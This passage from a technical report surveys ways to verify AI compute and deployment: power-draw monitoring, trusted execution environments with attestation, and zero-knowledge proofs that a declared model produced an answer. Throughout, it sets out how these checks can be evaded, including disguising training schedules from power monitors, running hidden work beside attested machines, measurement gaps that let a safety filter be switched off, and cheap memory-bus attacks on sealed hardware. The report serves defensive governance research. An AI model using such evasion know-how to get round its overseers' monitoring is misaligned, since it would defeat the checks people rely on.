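At a 1 per cent error rate, a day's 288 five-minute intervals would still produce about three false flags. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from the whole day before raising an alarm, and had three false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days. They also tested eight ways to disguise training. The most effective was to make the schedule extremely irregular, which hid 73 per cent of the intervals. The day-long test still caught 87 per cent of these runs. In a small experiment on a real chip, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93 per cent more computation.

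These results depend on how realistic the simulation is. The researchers based the training data on published measurements but designed the serving data themselves, without checking it against recordings from real data centres. Some honest serving also has a regular rhythm, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight. Batteries that smooth a data centre's power could mask the rhythm at the meter, and an operator might install them only to protect the grid. The verifier could then place a meter between the batteries and the chips.

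The utility's own readings would be much less informative. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts. The utility would notice a load that large but could not tell from its size alone that the site was running AI. They consider power monitoring useful mainly as a supplement to satellite and aerial surveillance, and point out that a secret site could generate its own electricity.

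### How much computing could stay hidden

Recognising a type of work from a chip's power draw is easier than measuring how much of it the chip has done, because the energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that it varied about 25-fold in their measurements on Nvidia A100 chips. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, they calculated how much hidden computing a power meter would fail to rule out, assuming that the meter was perfect and that the declared work had really run.

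The verifier has to allow for the highest energy use that honest work could explain. A cheater can run the declared work more cheaply and spend the difference on something else:

*most hidden operations = uncertainty about honest energy use ÷ energy of the cheapest hidden operation*

For example, an A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit format. If the operator declares 42 per cent of this, the declared work comes to 131 trillion operations, each using between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule. That leaves about 143 joules of uncertainty. Idle power and other overheads add another 41. The cheapest hidden operation uses 0.51 trillionths of a joule, so the most that could stay hidden in one second is:

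*(143 + 41) ÷ (0.51 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 361 trillion operations*

This is 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the declared format, which is possible because hidden work may use a simpler format that runs faster. The calculation also assumes that everything favours the cheater at once, which may not be possible. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run. Even this lower figure is too high for compute accounting, which has to show that declared work filled all the capacity.

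The limit fell to 0.059 under much stricter conditions. The verifier would have to rerun the declared work, observe the chip's clock speed, and assume that any hidden work resembled two particular language-model computations. The chip also could not be idling in a cold state. Nobody yet has a deployable way to observe the clock speed independently, and without that observation, rerunning the work leaves a limit of about 1. Kimpson and colleagues did not calculate a limit for several chips together, so there is no comparable figure for a data centre.

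### A mismatch is not a verdict

Used alone, a power signal can show that a chip probably ran something other than its declared work, but it cannot identify the model or the purpose of the work. Kimpson's check gave hidden training and ordinary non-AI computing almost the same scores. It also flagged a run that discarded every change to the model and so trained nothing. He compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

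The opposite error matters more for controlling deployment, because the check, like a flexHEG, cannot distinguish harmful uses of a permitted model from harmless ones. Versions of a model that share the same design, with and without safeguards, would probably also be very hard to distinguish. Power measurement can therefore help enforce a rule that certain chips may only serve users, but not a rule about what those users may ask.

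### What a power trace reveals

Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as "content-agnostic" because the software never accesses a model or its data. That is true of how they collect the readings, but someone with a detailed enough recording may be able to infer the content. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered the designs and parameters of AI models from physical emissions.

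Power measurements may also expose users' text. Some models are divided into many parts called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that reconstructed users' text from the pattern of experts used. MATS's web page *Gabriel Kulp* describes a research project, led by Kulp, that proposes observing this pattern through power fluctuations, radio or sound, and then guessing the tokens. The project aims to demonstrate such leaks on a data-centre chip fitted with sensors. If the method works on busy commercial systems, a verifier's sensor could be used to read conversations.

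The risk depends heavily on how detailed the recording is. A building's meter that takes two readings a second measures the combined power of thousands of chips and would probably reveal little about any one user, though it could show when a company was training a model. A sensor on one chip that takes 10 million readings a second is much more dangerous. Some of that detail is unnecessary. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their rate to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only from 97 to 95 per cent. An agreement could set the lowest rate that works and require the readings to be analysed inside the data centre, so that only alarms leave. Otherwise the verifier could keep the recordings and re-examine them later, as it could with archived traffic.

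Operators could also block leaks at the source. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* concludes that component costs should not prevent operators from limiting leaks from a group of server racks to around a few thousand bits a second. Some of these defences might hide the patterns the verifier needs, so the operator and verifier would have to design the sensors and shielding together. So far, researchers have tested power-based checks only in laboratories and simulations.

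## Sealed computing environments that report what they run

A power sensor may show that a chip is training a model when it should be serving users, but it cannot identify the model or show whether a safety filter was running. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor sealed off from whoever operates the machine, can supply some of this information by attesting to the software it has loaded. Companies already sell AI services that run in TEEs, mainly to assure customers that nobody at the company can read their prompts.

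Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, proposes a second use for the same attestation, which could show an auditor that every request passed through a safety check without revealing any requests. She wrote the analysis during a fellowship at MIRI, and the views are her own. She is enthusiastic about the idea but spends half of the analysis on what could go wrong.

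### From start-up to the first prompt

Cloud companies usually encrypt data in storage and on the network, but a processor has to decrypt the data to work on it. At that moment, the operator's software can normally read it. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describe a prototype that closes this gap and runs an encrypted AI model on sample health data. Suppose that a hospital wants to send patients' records to a model on a rented machine:

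1. **Memory encryption.** The processor generates a key when it starts and keeps it where no software can read it. It encrypts whatever the sealed environment writes to main memory, so the operator finds only scrambled data there.
2. **Measurement.** The processor hashes each program as it loads and adds the hash to a running record.
3. **The chip's identity.** The manufacturer has built a unique secret key into the chip. This key certifies another key, which signs reports, and anyone can trace the certificates back to the manufacturer.
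4. **The signed report.** The hospital sends a new random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the measurement, and a public key that the sealed environment has just generated.
5. **Release.** The hospital checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects. Only then does it encrypt the records with the environment's public key and send them.

The running record in the second step works like this, where *H* is a hash function:

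*new record = H(old record, hash of the next program)*

Changing any of the programs or their loading order changes the final value. The random number in the fourth step stops the operator from reusing an old report, and the public key ties the report to this connection. The model's owner can make the same checks before releasing the key that decrypts the model's parameters.

Early versions, such as Intel's SGX, sealed a single program and had little memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX can seal a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, so developers no longer need to write special software. Nvidia's H100 AI chip has a confidential mode with its own key and report, and it can exchange encrypted data with the processor beside it. The largest models need many AI chips, and extending the seal across all of them is harder.

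*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that attestation proves which code is running, not that the code is harmless. If the hospital approved a program that copied every record to another server, the report would still be valid. Somebody therefore has to read the source code and confirm that the running program came from it. The best evidence that it did is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file with the same hash.

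### Services whose operators cannot read the prompts

Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil have built private AI services on sealed virtual machines, and Gloria Z finds the same pattern in their published designs. Before sending a prompt, the user's app asks the server for an attestation and checks it. The app then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the sealed environment, so the company's other servers carry the traffic but cannot read it. To make the check meaningful, the companies publish logs of the software they run or give auditors a way to inspect the code.

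WhatsApp's version runs on AMD processors and Nvidia H100 chips. Even the staff who operate the service cannot log in to the sealed machines in the usual way, according to a former WhatsApp engineer in Code Like Girl's *How WhatsApp Built Cloud AI Without Breaking Its Biggest Promise?*.

The designs also have to stop a company, or someone who has broken into its network, from sending one person's requests to a compromised machine. Relays can make this harder by hiding who sent a request. A public log of software releases helps too, because a version made to spy on one user would either appear in the log or fail the app's check.

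More companies adopted the technology in 2026. Meta introduced a sealed "Incognito Chat" in May. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported that the Canadian company Cohere planned to open its serving software to independent auditors. In late November, OpenAI announced a closed test of a similar service, Private Inference. IT之家's *迈出"全民隐私智能"第一步* noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the participating customers or a launch date.

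Some providers had serious security failures that same month, although the sealed hardware itself did not fail in the cases known so far. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes a test in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. The test exposed a breach at Phala, which runs only sealed AI services. The affected server had been left in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another provider, NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code through a flaw in the software inside the sealed environment.

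Miller found only one professional audit of the software that these smaller providers use. Volunteers also review it, but four of their reviews, including his own, missed a weakness in the encryption of a third service, Venice. These companies handle a tiny share of the world's AI traffic, so their record is little evidence about Apple's or Google's. But it suggests that users who cannot inspect the software themselves should ask who has inspected it.

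### Screening requests without showing them to anyone

A company that cannot read its users' prompts also cannot notice when one of them asks for help with a weapon. When Meta announced Incognito Chat, Mark Zuckerberg did not address how the company would detect misuse, as The Decoder's *Meta AI gets a private mode* pointed out. Under Gloria Z's proposal, the sealed software would do the checking:

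1. The request enters the sealed environment, which checks that the user has permission. A separate service could confirm the user's age, for example, without revealing who the user is.
2. A safety filter scans the request.
3. If the filter flags it, the request goes to a second sealed system, which decides what to do under its own rules, including rules on privacy.
4. The software adds a summary to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The summary covers the computing used and other details about the job, but not the text.

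An auditor would request an attestation from each machine and review the code it identifies. If that code lets no request bypass the filter, the auditor knows that every request to that machine was filtered. The auditor could be a regulator or an outside group checking that a government does not use AI for surveillance.

The second system partly serves to reduce false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand, a service with a million requests a day would have about 1,000 false alarms a day. A second system that wrongly upheld 1 per cent of these would leave about ten, if the two systems made independent mistakes. But two AI models trained on similar data might well make the same mistakes.

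Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, prototyped the basic step. Their software runs an AI agent and an open-source filter inside a sealed environment on Amazon's cloud. Each reply can come with a signed report that contains the measurement of the filter software and a hash of the request and the reply. The developer does not have to reveal how the agent works. In tests, the researchers altered the filter's code, the report and the reply, and the user's check detected every change.

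The sealed version took 34 per cent longer to respond on average, and its machine cost about 18 times as much to rent as the small server the agent would otherwise need. Generating a report added about a tenth of a second. In the test, both the agent's main model and the filter's model ran on outside services, so the report could show that the software had called those services, but a user would still have to trust the services' responses.

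Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their method as a proof of safety. In their test, the well-known filter Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 per cent of unsafe material, and 41 per cent of the items it flagged were harmless. The filter's code also has to be public so that users can work out which measurement to expect, but this lets a dishonest developer study the code for ways around the filter.

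Keeping the filter secret would avoid that problem but create a worse one for users. Each new version of the filter produces a new measurement, so the report reveals any change an operator makes. But users can check whether the new version looks for weapons or for political dissent only if the code is public. If it is secret, they have little protection against a gradual widening of the filter's scope.

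### Patterns across many requests

A filter that examines one request at a time cannot detect some misuse, which is the reason Anthropic gave for keeping business customers' data for 30 days. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* relays the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. The most private kind of sealed service could not connect the two conversations, because it starts each session with an empty memory.

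A sealed screening system would therefore have to keep some history in encrypted form. OpenAI has been rolling out Private Safety Processing, which also relies on stored conversations, to a small group of companies since September. According to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), Anthropic has also opened a test version of its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets companies keep their own data. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's scheme does not cover consumer ChatGPT accounts.

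*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists other, more practical challenges, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Appeals are difficult because nobody at the company can read the disputed conversation unless the customer shares it.

Some privacy advocates would object even to a perfect system. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that sealed hardware does not resolve the conflict between AI and encrypted messaging. Encrypted messaging is meant to keep a conversation private to the people in it, and an AI system that processes the messages gains access to them from outside that group, even if it never discloses their contents.

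### Testing a model that the auditor cannot see

Sealed environments could also help with safety tests. An auditor may not want the company to see the test questions, and the company does not want the auditor to copy its model. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a test that keeps both secret. The company and the auditor each check the environment's attestation before sending in the encrypted model and test. The environment then runs the test and publishes only a signed report with the result and hashes of the model and the test.

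When the company later serves users from a sealed environment, the software also compares the model's hash with the one in the audit report and does not run the model if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the prompt and the reply to the audited model and its score. A user who received a dangerous answer could show it and the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

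The researchers tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They compressed the model to 4-bit numbers to save memory and gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed model, ordinary processor, sealed | 1.84 | $5.80 |
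| Compressed model, ordinary processor, not sealed | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Uncompressed model on an Nvidia L40S chip, not sealed | 202 | $0.12 |

A 200-token answer would take about 109 seconds in the sealed environment and one second on the Nvidia chip. Most of this gap has nothing to do with the seal. Moving from the AI chip to an ordinary processor multiplied the cost by about 22, and sealing the environment then multiplied it by 2.2:

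*21.7 × 2.2 ≈ 48 times the cost*

Nitro Enclaves cannot use AI chips. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on chips with a confidential mode could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they have not built one. The compressed model also answered only 51 per cent of the knowledge test questions correctly, against 59 per cent for the uncompressed version. A regulator would have to decide whether a compressed model's safety score applies to the full model.

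Everyone involved has to trust whoever makes the sealed hardware, in this case Amazon. Running the same audit on several makers' hardware would help against false results but increase the risk of leaks. Suppose that each of three products has a 10 per cent chance of being secretly broken, independently of the others. An attacker who wanted all three to give the same false result would need to have broken all of them, which has a probability of 0.1 per cent. But breaking any one would be enough to steal the model, and the chance of that is:

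*1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 per cent*

### Settings that the measurement leaves out

A measurement is useful only if it covers everything that affects how the system behaves. For example, if a safety filter can be turned off in a separate file, and the chip hashes the program but not that file, the report looks the same whether the filter is on or off. Gloria Z thinks such omissions may be the most likely way for these systems to fail, because a cheater could exploit them without breaking any cryptography. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's service, it heavily emphasised incomplete measurement as a source of weaknesses.

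The processor takes the measurement at start-up, so an attacker who later gains control of the operating system could change files that the chip has already hashed. Designers therefore remove whatever the service does not need, such as remote login and tools for installing software. Tinfoil's design includes its settings file in the measurement. A small program runs first, enforces those settings, collects attestations from the attached AI chips and adds the results to the signed report.

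Hashing a model has similar pitfalls. If the software computes the hash before it compresses the parameters, the hash may not match the model that runs. A careless method could also give two very different models the same hash. Skilled auditors can find these ordinary engineering mistakes, but they have to check again after every update.

### Trusting the manufacturer's keys

The signature on an attestation proves only that the signer holds a key the manufacturer has certified. Anyone who stole such a key, or could certify a new one, could sign a report about any software without using the chip the report describes. The main certificates belong to AMD, Intel and Nvidia, all American companies. An auditor who relies on their reports has to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the AI company.

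Trusting the manufacturer instead of the AI company makes sense when the company is the suspect and the manufacturer has no reason to help it cheat. But keys can leak without the manufacturer's help. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers extracted a root secret from an older AMD server processor using software alone.

Gloria Z considers this dependence the hardest part of the technology to accept, and suggests several ways to reduce it. An auditor could require signatures from several companies' hardware. A chip could derive its identity from tiny variations in its own circuits, so the manufacturer would not have to create and install a key. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan, which some commercial products already use, would let outsiders study how the security parts work, but would not prove that the factory followed the design.

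### Physical attacks by the machine's owner

Sealed environments protect data mainly from software under the operator's control. In 2025, researchers showed that an owner with physical access to a machine could bypass this protection by attaching cheap equipment that observes or alters traffic between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Products affected | Cost of equipment | Manufacturers' replies |
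|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on machines with older DDR4 memory | About $50 | Intel and AMD: physical attacks are out of scope |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on machines with DDR4 memory | Up to about $1,000 | Intel: outside the protection offered |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on machines with newer DDR5 memory; also Nvidia's confidential computing, through its reliance on the processor | Under $1,000 | Intel: out of scope. AMD: no fix planned |

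Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives the range of costs for the first two attacks, and The Hacker News (2025) lists the products that Battering RAM affects. The third attack matters most for AI because it affects the sealed virtual machines that private AI services depend on. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) obtained a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them produce valid reports for software running with no protection, including work that should have been in Nvidia's confidential mode. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

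The weakness comes from a design compromise. To encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes, manufacturers adopted a simpler method, in which the same data in the same place always looks the same after encryption. Intel told the researchers it could not fix this by updating existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that a fix requires hardware changes.

Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it still considers attacks of this type out of scope. AMD says the same in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and adds that it plans no mitigation. In December 2025, however, AMD released updates for a different flaw that required physical access, even though it considered that flaw out of scope too (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

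The manufacturers' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer. A large cloud company guards its buildings, and few of its employees could attach anything to a server unnoticed. The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. The position is much less reassuring to a regulator, because in a dispute over AI rules the suspect may be the owner of the building.

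Chuang and colleagues report that some users of sealed hardware now accept attestations only from chips in places known to be secure, or from a list of individual chips. Such a list should also prevent someone from using one stolen key to fake attestations for a whole data centre, since an auditor could notice the same chip's identity appearing repeatedly. But somebody has to inspect the site and keep a register, so the auditor would learn who owns the chips and where they are, though not what users type.

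### Work that runs beside the attested system

Even an accurate report describes only one sealed environment. The operator can start a second virtual machine on the same hardware, with a different model and no filter, and the first cannot detect it. An auditor might receive accurate reports from every chip in a data centre while some of the computing happened outside the environments they describe.

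Gloria Z works through an example with 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 1 per cent of this capacity is hidden, the secret work gets:

*10,000 × 0.01 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second*

MIRI has proposed a treaty with a strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations for training a model. The hidden work would reach it in:

*10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days*

Real training rarely uses all of a chip's capacity. At 40 per cent efficiency it would take about 290 days, which is still short enough to matter.

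Secret deployment needs even less. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 200 billion operations to produce each token, so the hidden 1 per cent could in theory generate 500,000 tokens a second. Memory speed would make the real rate much lower, but a small group with a forbidden model would need only a tiny fraction of that rate.

Compute accounting would have to be accurate to within 1 per cent to rule out hidden work on this scale, and power measurement alone is far less accurate than that. Gloria Z suggests combining it with recomputation and memory challenges, so that a cheater would have to keep false evidence consistent across all three, but she acknowledges that nobody has a settled design.

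A more direct approach would be to read the counters that processors already use to track their own activity. These could reveal undeclared work, but researchers have shown that they can also reveal secrets from inside a sealed environment. The auditor would need counters detailed enough to measure the total amount of work but too coarse to show what the work was, and it isn't yet clear that this is possible.

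### A dishonest company and a hostile state

How much these gaps matter depends on who might cheat. For example, a company that has promised to run a safety filter might quietly turn it off to save money. Suppose that it rents machines in a cloud provider's guarded building, has no influence over Intel or Nvidia, and could face lawsuits if an employee exposed it. Sealed hardware would make this fraud much harder if independent auditors had checked the measurement and the code. The company could still run an unfiltered copy of the model elsewhere, but it would struggle to offer that copy to the public because users' apps would reject it.

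A government that secretly wanted to break a treaty would have far more options. It could take machines apart before inspectors arrived, pressure a chip manufacturer, and have its intelligence services steal keys. It would also not need to offer its secret model to the public. China would have little reason to accept reports that depend on American companies' keys, and the United States would be just as wary of Chinese ones. For this reason, the MIRI working paper on network taps avoids relying on any processor that both sides must trust.

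Commercial demand will probably not make sealed environments as secure against states as against cloud providers. Customers pay for protection from cloud providers that might look at their data, so companies have good reasons to improve measurements, publish code and fix bugs. Gloria Z points out that companies gain little from making the same products withstand a state. As of December 2026, sealed AI services are on sale, while signed proofs that a filter ran and attestable audits exist as prototypes. Using attestation to account for everything in a data centre has only been proposed.

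## Mathematical proofs that a declared model was run

A company can also use a mathematical proof, rather than a chip manufacturer's key, to show which model produced an answer. It publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, then attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model produces that answer from the given prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, whoever checks it learns nothing about the model's parameters. The proof can also hide the prompt by using a commitment to the prompt in place of the prompt itself.

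Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The difficulty is that proving an answer takes far more computing than producing it. Checking the proof takes much less computing than generating it, and a simple test of matrix multiplication shows why.

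### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Language models spend most of their computation multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Suppose a company claims that *AB = C*, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying *A* by *B* again would take 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications. The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a shortcut. The verifier picks a random column of 4,096 numbers, *r*, and tests whether:

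*A(Br) = Cr*

Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes only 4,096² multiplications, and the test does this three times. The saving is therefore:

*4,096³ ÷ (3 × 4,096²) = 4,096 ÷ 3 ≈ 1,365 times*

For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the company reports a matrix *C* with 51 instead of 50. If the verifier picks *r* = (2, 3), then *A(Br)* is (104, 236) and *Cr* is (104, 239), and the difference reveals the error. If it picks *r* = (1, 0), the zero cancels the column that contains the error, and the test misses it. The company must hand over *C* before it knows *r*, because otherwise it could put errors where the test would miss them.

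Unlucky choices of *r* are rare when its entries can take many values. If *C* is wrong, some row of *AB − C* contains a nonzero number. Whatever the other entries of *r* are, only one value of the entry that multiplies this number can make the row's product with *r* zero. In arithmetic with *p* possible values, a wrong answer therefore passes with a probability of at most 1/*p* (*Maverick*, 2026). With the 31-bit numbers used in some recent systems, that is about one in two billion.

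However, Freivalds' test requires giving the verifier all three matrices, which reveal the model's parameters and values calculated from the user's prompt. The test also saves no work when *B* is a single column, as *Maverick* points out. This is usually the case when a model generates one token for one user, so a verifier would do better to wait and check many tokens together.

### From one multiplication to a whole model

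To prove that a whole model was run while keeping it secret, the prover must first express the model as arithmetic over a finite field. This usually means using whole numbers that return to zero on reaching a prime number *p*. If *p* is 7, for example, 3 × 5 = 1, because 15 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. The prover then commits to the parameters and intermediate results, and proves that each step follows from the one before.

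This arithmetic is exact, but wrapping makes cheating possible, because an equation can hold after wrapping even though it is false for ordinary numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that prevents this by limiting the size of every calculation. Adding 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers gives at most about 537 million, which is less than the system's prime, 2,130,706,433, so the total cannot wrap.

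Many proof systems check long sums with a method called sumcheck, which also relies on random challenges:

1. The prover claims a total for a sum with, say, a billion terms.
2. It sends a short formula, *g*, where *g(0)* should be the sum of one half of the terms and *g(1)* the sum of the other half. The verifier checks that they add up to the total.
3. The verifier picks a random number *s* and asks the prover to justify *g(s)*, which blends the two halves into a sum half as long.
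4. They repeat this until one term remains, and the verifier checks that term against the commitment.

A prover that lies about the total has to send a false formula. Two different formulas of this kind agree at very few points, so *g(s)* is almost certainly false too, and the prover has to keep lying until a check against the commitment exposes the lie. Checking a sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. In practice the prover derives each challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far, so anybody can check the finished proof later. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the prover also mixes in random numbers that hide the real values without affecting the checks.

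Rounding is harder to handle because, as in the traffic audits, a chip's results depend on the order in which it adds numbers. Most proof systems therefore replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers and fixes every rounding step in advance. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. Whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

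Small differences soon add up over a long reply. Solberg reports that FlashProve's whole-number model disagreed with the ordinary one at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts. If the disagreements were independent, the chance that a 100-token reply matched throughout would be:

*0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1 per cent*

Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's version at every position. A company that wants to prove exact answers must therefore serve the whole-number model to its users.

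Some steps are awkward to write as addition and multiplication. One is softmax, which uses exponentials to calculate how much weight the model gives each earlier token. The usual solution is to list the permitted inputs and outputs in a table and prove that every pair the model used appears in it. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Sable needs about 700 billion of these lookups, or 43 million per token. Because softmax compares each token with all the earlier ones, the number of lookups it needs grows with the square of the text's length.

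According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), these proofs are so slow partly because AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover must also process every intermediate result again. In one system, proving a single step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on a model with 7 billion parameters took 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The proof fitted on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software worked through one layer at a time.

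### From image recognition to 400 billion parameters

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) begins its history of the field in 2017. By 2021 a system called zkCNN could prove that a convolutional network, a type mostly used to process images, had produced a given output. Proofs for language models came later. In 2025 *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) proved that GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, had produced an answer. The proof took 21.8 seconds on a server without an AI chip. Xia and colleagues think the test used 32 tokens. If the server could do 500 billion operations a second, running GPT-2 on that many tokens would take about 16 milliseconds, which would make the proof roughly 1,400 times slower than running the model. A later system, DeepProve, proved up to 174 GPT-2 tokens a minute, which is about 700 times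 slower than running the model on the same assumption.

The table compares an early system for larger models with the two most detailed results of November 2026. The zkLLM figures come from Xia and colleagues and from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The FlashProve figures come mainly from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

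| | zkLLM (2024) | FlashProve (2026) | Sable (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 13 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion in use for each token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion parameters |
| Hardware | One Nvidia A100 | One Nvidia H100 and 24 processor cores | One Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 |
| Proving time | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request, in batches | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
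| Proof size | Under 0.2 MB | 18.8 MB | 141 MB |
| Checking time | 2.4 seconds (for a model with 7 billion parameters) | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Slowdown against ordinary inference | About 2,400 times | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the parameters? | Yes | Yes | No |

The slowdown for zkLLM is an estimate. Processing 2,048 tokens takes two operations per parameter for each token:

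*2 × 13 billion × 2,048 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹³ operations*

An A100 running at half its top speed of 312 trillion operations a second would finish the computation in about a third of a second, but the proof took 803 seconds.

The last two slowdowns have different baselines. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Solberg compared Sable with his own software for the whole-number model, which processed prompts 2.7 times more slowly than a standard program when handling 32 requests at once. If the same gap applied throughout, Sable would be more than 100 times slower than standard software.

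Progress has still been fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the model that FlashProve handles at about 110 tokens a second. A start-up called Attestable claimed in August that it could prove 53 tokens a second from Gemma 4 31B on one H100, with proofs of up to about 8 MB. That would be roughly 150 times slower than ordinary inference. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company calls these alpha results, and Attestable has not published its code, so outsiders cannot confirm them.

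Even the best of these methods is expensive for a large service. At FlashProve's slowdown, a company that proved every reply would need at least 70 extra chips for each chip that served users. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, or $64,000 a day for a service with a million such requests daily. FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, and many real conversations are much longer.

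### Who can check a proof, and what they learn

Anyone with the model's commitment, the prompt and the reply can check a FlashProve proof on an ordinary computer. This suits users, who already have their own prompts and replies. A regulator checking the same proofs would have to receive people's prompts, which a system without centralised surveillance should avoid. Proofs about committed prompts would solve this, but the regulator would also need evidence that the commitments came from real requests.

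FlashProve hides a model's parameters but not its architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the parameters. Sable hides much less. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the whole model, and a proof that covers several users' requests exposes all their prompts to whoever checks it. He therefore recommends Sable for open-weight models and for auditors.

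The company can change its model by publishing a new commitment, which takes FlashProve about 39 minutes to prepare. It can't do so secretly, because proofs for the new model would fail against the old commitment. The person checking the proof decides which commitment to accept and how strict the test is. An optional setting in FlashProve accepts tokens other than the model's first choice, but Ticong points out that this gives weaker evidence of how the text was produced.

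### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can show that a declared model produced an answer, but not that the model is safe. A company could commit to a model with no safeguards and produce valid proofs that its dangerous answers came from that model. It could also prove that it had run a safety filter, since filters are often neural networks too, but the proof would not make the filter more accurate.

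The commitment might also belong to the wrong model. Ticong says that customers need to get it from a trusted party, not just from the company they are checking. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model one layer at a time, includes a check of the commitment against the announced model. For open-weight models, anyone can calculate Sable's commitment from the published file. For a secret model, an evaluator could demand a proof with every answer in its safety tests, and users could later check that their own proofs refer to the same commitment. This would link the tested model to the one on sale without revealing its parameters, and is probably the most valuable near-term use of these proofs.

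The proofs also differ in how much of the reply they cover. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token. It can check every token, but a reply that the company had cut short would still pass, and the proof does not cover the random choice of words that most chatbots use. Sable covers every token, the rule for ending the reply and the random choices.

Like attestation, a proof does not show what else the company's chips were doing. Song (2026) stresses in *FlashProve-Next* that a proof shows the company holds a record of the correct computation, but not which chips did the work. Proving would even make compute accounting harder, because the verifier would have to account for the proving work, which could take dozens of times as much computation as serving users.

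### Proofs of training

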